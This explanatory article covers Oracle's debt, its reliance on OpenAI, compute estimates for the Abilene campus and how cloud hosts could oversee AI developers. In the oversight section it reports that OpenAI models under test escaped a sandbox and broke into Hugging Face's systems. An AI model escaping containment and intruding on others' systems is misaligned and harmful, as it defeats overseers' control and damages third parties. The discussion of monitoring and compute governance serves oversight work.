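A 40% margin on $225 billion of revenue would give Oracle $90 billion of profit. Oracle expected $166 billion of that revenue to come from cloud infrastructure, which would provide $58 billion of profit at a 35% margin. To provide the remaining $32 billion, the other $59 billion of revenue would need a 54% margin after sales, research and administrative costs. The same calculation for fiscal 2026 gives a margin of about 46% on Oracle's other revenue. Oracle can reach its target only if its older businesses become more profitable or cloud infrastructure earns a margin above 35%.

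### Dependence on OpenAI

OpenAI's $300 billion commitment equals 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. That is an upper-end estimate of OpenAI's share, because OpenAI has already used some of the computing it ordered and Oracle doesn't publish how much remains. Microsoft and Amazon also have large contracts with OpenAI. Dunya News' *Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2028* (2026) notes that they have much more other revenue than Oracle, and that OpenAI loses money. OpenAI must pay all three companies from the same funds.

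In the risk factors of its annual report, Oracle warns, without naming OpenAI, that if a key customer could not pay, it might be left with data centers, equipment and debt but no revenue to match. Oracle also says that some of its customers "may be highly leveraged" and that credit checks and prepayments cannot remove the risk.

Some of OpenAI's money also comes from the companies that benefit when OpenAI spends it. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. In a similar arrangement, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips, which Oracle is also buying.

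Critics call this circular financing. The business is real, since Oracle receives working chips and people pay to use ChatGPT, but the arrangement makes it hard to tell how much demand would remain if the suppliers stopped investing. A single piece of bad news can also hurt every company involved. At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Oracle felt it had to say it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments", according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Its shares still fell 2.5% that day.

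Oracle's better answer is that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. If OpenAI failed while other developers were still short of chips, Oracle could rent the data centers to them. That would work much less well if OpenAI failed because overall demand for AI had weakened, since Oracle would be looking for tenants at the same time as other data center owners.

### Lenders, bondholders and employees

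S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, in July 2026. Another cut would make its bonds junk, which many funds aren't allowed to hold. Moody's was worried in late 2025 that Oracle's debt could reach four times its earnings, according to eWeek's *Oracle Lease Commitments Surge Nearly 150% Amid AI Infrastructure Expansion*. Oracle prioritizes keeping an investment-grade rating and wants its debt, minus cash, to be below 3.5 times adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization in fiscal 2029.

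Investors can also buy credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. EconoTimes reported that the quoted price for five years of protection on Oracle reached 295 basis points on 19 October 2026, or $295,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. Under the usual assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implies roughly a 5% chance of default each year. The true probability is likely lower, because sellers of protection charge extra for taking the risk.

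*Oracle Announces $45B–$50B 2026 Capital Raise for Cloud Expansion* describes a class action by bondholders who accuse Oracle of misleading them about its AI spending commitments. They had bought bonds in an $18 billion sale in September 2025, weeks before the $38 billion in loans for the Vantage campuses became public. Vantage was the borrower on those loans, so part of the dispute is whether investors should count debt that relies on Oracle's rent as Oracle's own. Oracle can point out that newspapers had reported the $300 billion contract two weeks before the bond sale, and that investors could have guessed it would require a lot of borrowing.

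Oracle has cut jobs too. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle was planning thousands of layoffs as data center spending strained its cash. Layoffs help profits but do little to pay for chips. In the quarter to August, Oracle spent $342 million less on sales, marketing and research than a year earlier, a reduction equal to about 1% of that quarter's capital expenditure.

### "Fully funded"

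On 28 October 2026 Oracle tried to calm investors by promising to raise no more than $20 billion through May 2030, half in shares and half in debt, on top of the $20 billion of shares it had just sold. Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*, reports that Oracle also forecast $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected a negative figure. Maxson called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle", according to Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*.

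The limit excludes refinancing of old debt, and Oracle listed vendor financing separately. Oracle used the entire allowance within weeks by completing a $20 billion sale of shares and debt in November (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), so keeping the promise now means raising nothing more for three and a half years. Oracle's record on its funding plans is mixed. In June it announced that it planned to raise $40 billion during the fiscal year, which is consistent with the November sale, but it also said that it did not expect to issue more debt in 2026.

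On 20 November, after that sale, Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, but did not identify any.

The claim is plausible for the current fiscal year. Oracle's August cash and the November sale add up to about $56 billion. Of the $70 billion it planned to spend from its own cash, Oracle still had about $52 billion to spend after August. If operations keep bringing in $11.7 billion a quarter without large prepayments, it will need to draw about $17 billion from the $56 billion by the end of May, before dividends and debt repayments. Fiscal 2028 is harder to judge because Oracle expects another year of peak spending, doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half, and hasn't made visible to outsiders how much vendor financing it has arranged or on what terms.

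Even if Oracle has all the money it needs to build, it still depends on OpenAI to pay for what it ordered. If OpenAI paid only half of the contract's $60 billion yearly average in fiscal 2029, Oracle would receive $30 billion less, an amount equal to its entire free cash flow target for that year, and would still owe most of the rent and interest.

### From $328 to $145

Oracle's shares rose 36% on 10 September 2025, to a record close of about $328, after it announced the backlog that included OpenAI's contract. They fell 11% to $198.85 on 11 December, as Oracle's spending and lease commitments rose. By the start of February 2026, the shares had lost about half their value, or roughly $460 billion, since the September record, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*.

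In June Oracle reported better earnings than analysts expected, but its shares fell 9% in late trading. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats*, blamed the plan to raise another $40 billion. Backlog growth could still lift the shares, which rose 6% before the market opened in September when Oracle added $26 billion to its backlog (Reuters, *Oracle climbs as AI-fuelled backlog growth deflects spending worries*, 2026). The October limit on fundraising lifted the shares more, by 10.7% to $144.54, though they were still 56% below their record.

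The fall in Oracle's share price is a poor test of whether AI is in a bubble, although believers in a bubble can cite it as a sign that investors no longer take huge contracts at face value. Even if demand for AI is real and Oracle delivers everything OpenAI ordered, shareholders could be disappointed if interest and rent used up the profit or new shares diluted it. Investors seem to treat Oracle as a measure of the wider industry. Ehsan notes that other AI cloud companies' shares rose 2.1% to 5% on the day Oracle limited its fundraising.

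## What the computing power means for AI progress and oversight

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP. It is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and lawmakers use it to decide which developers need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, an amount the Abilene data center could perform in about eight hours.

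### From chips to training compute

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's eight buildings together have the computing power of 1.019 million H100s. One H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the campus has a peak speed of about 1.0 × 10²¹ operations a second. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates 1.1 × 10²¹ by counting Blackwell processors instead.

Training runs never reach peak speed, because processors spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the campus averaged 35% of its peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total would be:

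1.0 × 10²¹ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 300 times the EU threshold. Each row below changes only the assumptions it names.

| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 35% utilization, 100 days | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% utilization | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 50% utilization | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 270 days | 8.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic and 270 days | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

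The chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but less precisely. Training for longer also raises the total computation, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods.

### The models OpenAI trained there

OpenAI has trained at least two of its leading models at Abilene. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) named the campus as the training site of GPT-5.5. In November, Oracle said "Astra-6" was also trained there, almost certainly meaning GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

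OpenAI's own account also points to Abilene. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said its largest training run used more than 100,000 GPUs (AI processors) at "its Stargate site in Texas". Stargate has two other large Texas sites, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* listed neither as having any power online in July 2026.

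The run used far less than the finished campus. Only two buildings, with about 100,000 processors, were running before late May, and Oracle did not report six running until September. OpenAI used either all of the first two buildings or part of the first four. At 35% utilization for 100 days, 100,000 of these processors would do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. The total could be higher, since *GPT-6*, a commentator's page on the model, estimates that the main training phase lasted from January to July.

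The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives neither a location nor an amount of compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman confirmed the 100,000 GPUs but would not discuss the model's architecture.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also gave the 100,000 figure and mentioned plans for 400,000 GPUs, which matches the estimate for all of Abilene. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* took the first number to mean server racks. At 72 processors per rack, that would be 7.2 million, 18 times as many as the campus holds.

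### Abilene and its rivals

The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Abilene. It is less clear whether Colossus 2 also leads in electrical power. Epoch AI's data center directory lists it at 1,246 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists it at 946 megawatts, behind an Amazon site in Indiana. The lower figure matches an August estimate, so the ranking is probably out of date.

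The biggest site doesn't necessarily give one developer the most computing power, because several developers may share it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of that site. OpenAI is the only listed user of Abilene.

Project Jupiter in New Mexico would be much larger than either site is now. Epoch AI projects that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, five times Abilene's computing power, using about twice the electricity. If it gets the gas it needs, it could do 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, under the same 16-bit assumptions as before.

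### What forecasts expect

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It calculates that the computing power of the largest single site has grown more slowly, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continue, developers will have to devote more of each site to one training run, train for longer, use less precise arithmetic or connect several sites.

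Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No single Oracle campus is likely to have that many by then. The Shackelford campus is planned to have 3.6 million eventually, but Epoch AI expects it to have only about 310,000 at the start of 2027.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov models a 2027 training system on Abilene. He assumes three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilization and gets 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For 2028 he assumes 3 gigawatts of computers and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

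Nesov also expects data to run short. The 2027 model would ideally train on 350 trillion tokens (word fragments and similar units), but he assumes only 200 trillion unique tokens are available. The developer would have to repeat data and build a larger model than it otherwise would, so some of the extra compute would bring less improvement.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats a higher estimate, that data centers of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even the low end is three times the basic Abilene figure, so the estimate probably assumes newer chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that compute per model could keep growing at current rates until about 2030 without hitting fundamental limits on chipmaking or energy. Such global estimates can easily leave out local obstacles like Jupiter's missing pipeline.

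### More capacity, but not always a larger run

OpenAI's flagship model GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* suggests that OpenAI focused on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, and released GPT-5 before working out how to scale that stage up. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

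A large site is also useful for running many experiments. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Abilene has nearly three times the capacity that Atlanta had then, so it could repeat the training about 60 times a month. For researchers who don't yet know which methods work, 60 medium-sized tests may be more useful than one enormous run.

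Safety work uses chips that could otherwise serve ChatGPT's users. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside users let it operate tools, which the company says has a "significant compute cost".

All this makes training compute a less useful measure for regulators. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers get better results by letting finished models compute for longer, the size of the training run will reveal less about what a model can do. A regulator would then also need to know how a company uses its chips after training.

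### What Oracle could do as an overseer

Compute governance is the use of chips and data centers to monitor or regulate AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed one version. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model and report suspicious activity, as banks must do with their customers. Egan and Heim pointed out that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot easily recall an exported chip.

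Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers could secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them.

At Abilene, identifying the customer is trivial. Customer checks matter more in the rest of OCI, where a buyer could hide behind a shell company or split a large job among several accounts.

Reporting a large workload would be nearly as easy. Oracle knows how many processors it has provided to OpenAI and for how long, so it can calculate the most training compute they could have supplied. Two buildings running at full capacity for 100 days could perform at most 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. But Oracle can't count the computing OpenAI does on Microsoft's or Amazon's machines, so a regulator would have to combine reports from all of these companies.

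Verifying what OpenAI does with the chips is harder. Oracle could probably tell training from serving users by measuring power and network traffic, because training keeps thousands of processors exchanging data in step, while the load from users rises and falls through the day. It would have much more trouble finding out what data a model learned from or whether OpenAI had run a promised safety test. Oracle sells its large AI clusters as bare-metal servers, which run the customer's software with none of Oracle's underneath, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to keep its code and models secret. The companies have not published the terms on what Oracle may inspect.

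*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers ways around this problem, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Attached devices could suit Abilene because they would not require Oracle to read OpenAI's data, but someone would still have to design them so that neither company could tamper with them.

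An outside check would have some value, because OpenAI's own controls have failed. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since added stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a workload. A host that watched outgoing network connections might catch an escape that the developer missed, but it might also mistake ordinary research for an escape.

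Suspending service is Oracle's strongest power over OpenAI and the one it has least reason to use. OpenAI accounts for up to 45% of Oracle's contracted backlog, and Oracle would still owe its landlords rent after a suspension. Cloud companies do sometimes act against customers, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing surveillance data on Azure. But Microsoft could easily afford to lose that business. No one could count on Oracle to suspend OpenAI unless it had a legal duty to act and protection from a breach-of-contract claim.

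### Rules for developers, few for hosts

The United States briefly required the owners of such sites to report them. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, which Abilene's first building exceeds on its own. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but would not cover OpenAI, an American company.

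California came close to regulating compute hosts with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers, assess whether they intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' computing resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped those duties. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of computation the Abilene site could perform in a little over three days.

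The EU's AI Act also puts the main duties on the developer. OpenAI, not Oracle, published the *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the models' physical infrastructure. OpenAI needs Oracle's help to do this at Abilene, so it has to obtain the necessary security through its contract. European cybersecurity law applies directly to cloud companies, but it covers the security of their services, not what their customers train.

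### Oracle's security record

A compute provider also has to protect its customers' models from theft. In March 2025 a hacker calling himself rose87168 offered to sell six million records that he said came from Oracle Cloud's login systems. Oracle replied, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." The security news site BleepingComputer then reported that several companies had recognized their own data in samples from the hacker.

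In April Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken usernames from "two obsolete servers" that had never been part of OCI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont accused Oracle of wordplay, because it had renamed its older cloud service Oracle Classic, which let it deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud". Oracle's statements may all have been literally true, but the first one gave customers little reason to check whether they were affected.

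Hackers also took patient data from old servers at Oracle Health, Oracle's medical records business, early that year. In August 2025, the criminal group Clop exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite to steal data from companies that used it. No public information connects the three incidents to OpenAI's systems or to Abilene. They are better evidence about how Oracle maintains old systems and discloses breaches than about the security of its newest data centers. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and restricts access to them.

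### Ellison's views and money

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, is unusually enthusiastic about using AI to monitor people. At a meeting with analysts in September 2024, he described AI systems reviewing live video from police cameras and predicted that "citizens will be on their best behavior". Privacy advocates saw this as a plan for mass surveillance, but Ellison had presented it partly as a way to supervise the police, and said that viewing footage from officers' private breaks would require a court order.

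Ellison's foundation is also the main backer of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology. Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman reported in September 2025 that the foundation had given or pledged the institute more than £250 million. Former employees told them that the institute had promoted Oracle's products to governments, while the institute said it was independent of Oracle. The funding gives Ellison a stake in an organization prominent in AI policy, but it isn't evidence that he dictated any of its recommendations.

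### Chips abroad

Oracle's influence is easier to see in the fight over Biden's AI diffusion rule. The rule, published in January 2025, would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries outside a group of 18 close allies. American cloud companies could still have built data centers in those countries, within quotas and under security and reporting conditions. Before the rule's publication, Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and argued that it would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

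The rule's defenders wanted to keep the most powerful AI systems in places where the United States could protect them. Oracle had a direct commercial interest in the outcome because it rents out AI chips in countries that faced limits, including Indonesia. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia had also opposed the rule, so the decision can't be attributed to Oracle alone.

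Nine days later, OpenAI, Oracle and other companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Epoch AI lists G42 as the owner of the chips, so Oracle's role differs from its role in Texas. Epoch AI projects that the site will have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028.

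Stargate UAE still needs export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At Abilene's average of about 2.5 H100-equivalents per processor, those chips would supply the computing power of roughly 90,000 H100s, a third of the first stage's total. G42 would need more licenses for the rest, unless an American company supplied the chips under its own license. This gives the US government continuing leverage over Stargate UAE that it lacks over Abilene, where Oracle can install as many chips as it can buy and power.
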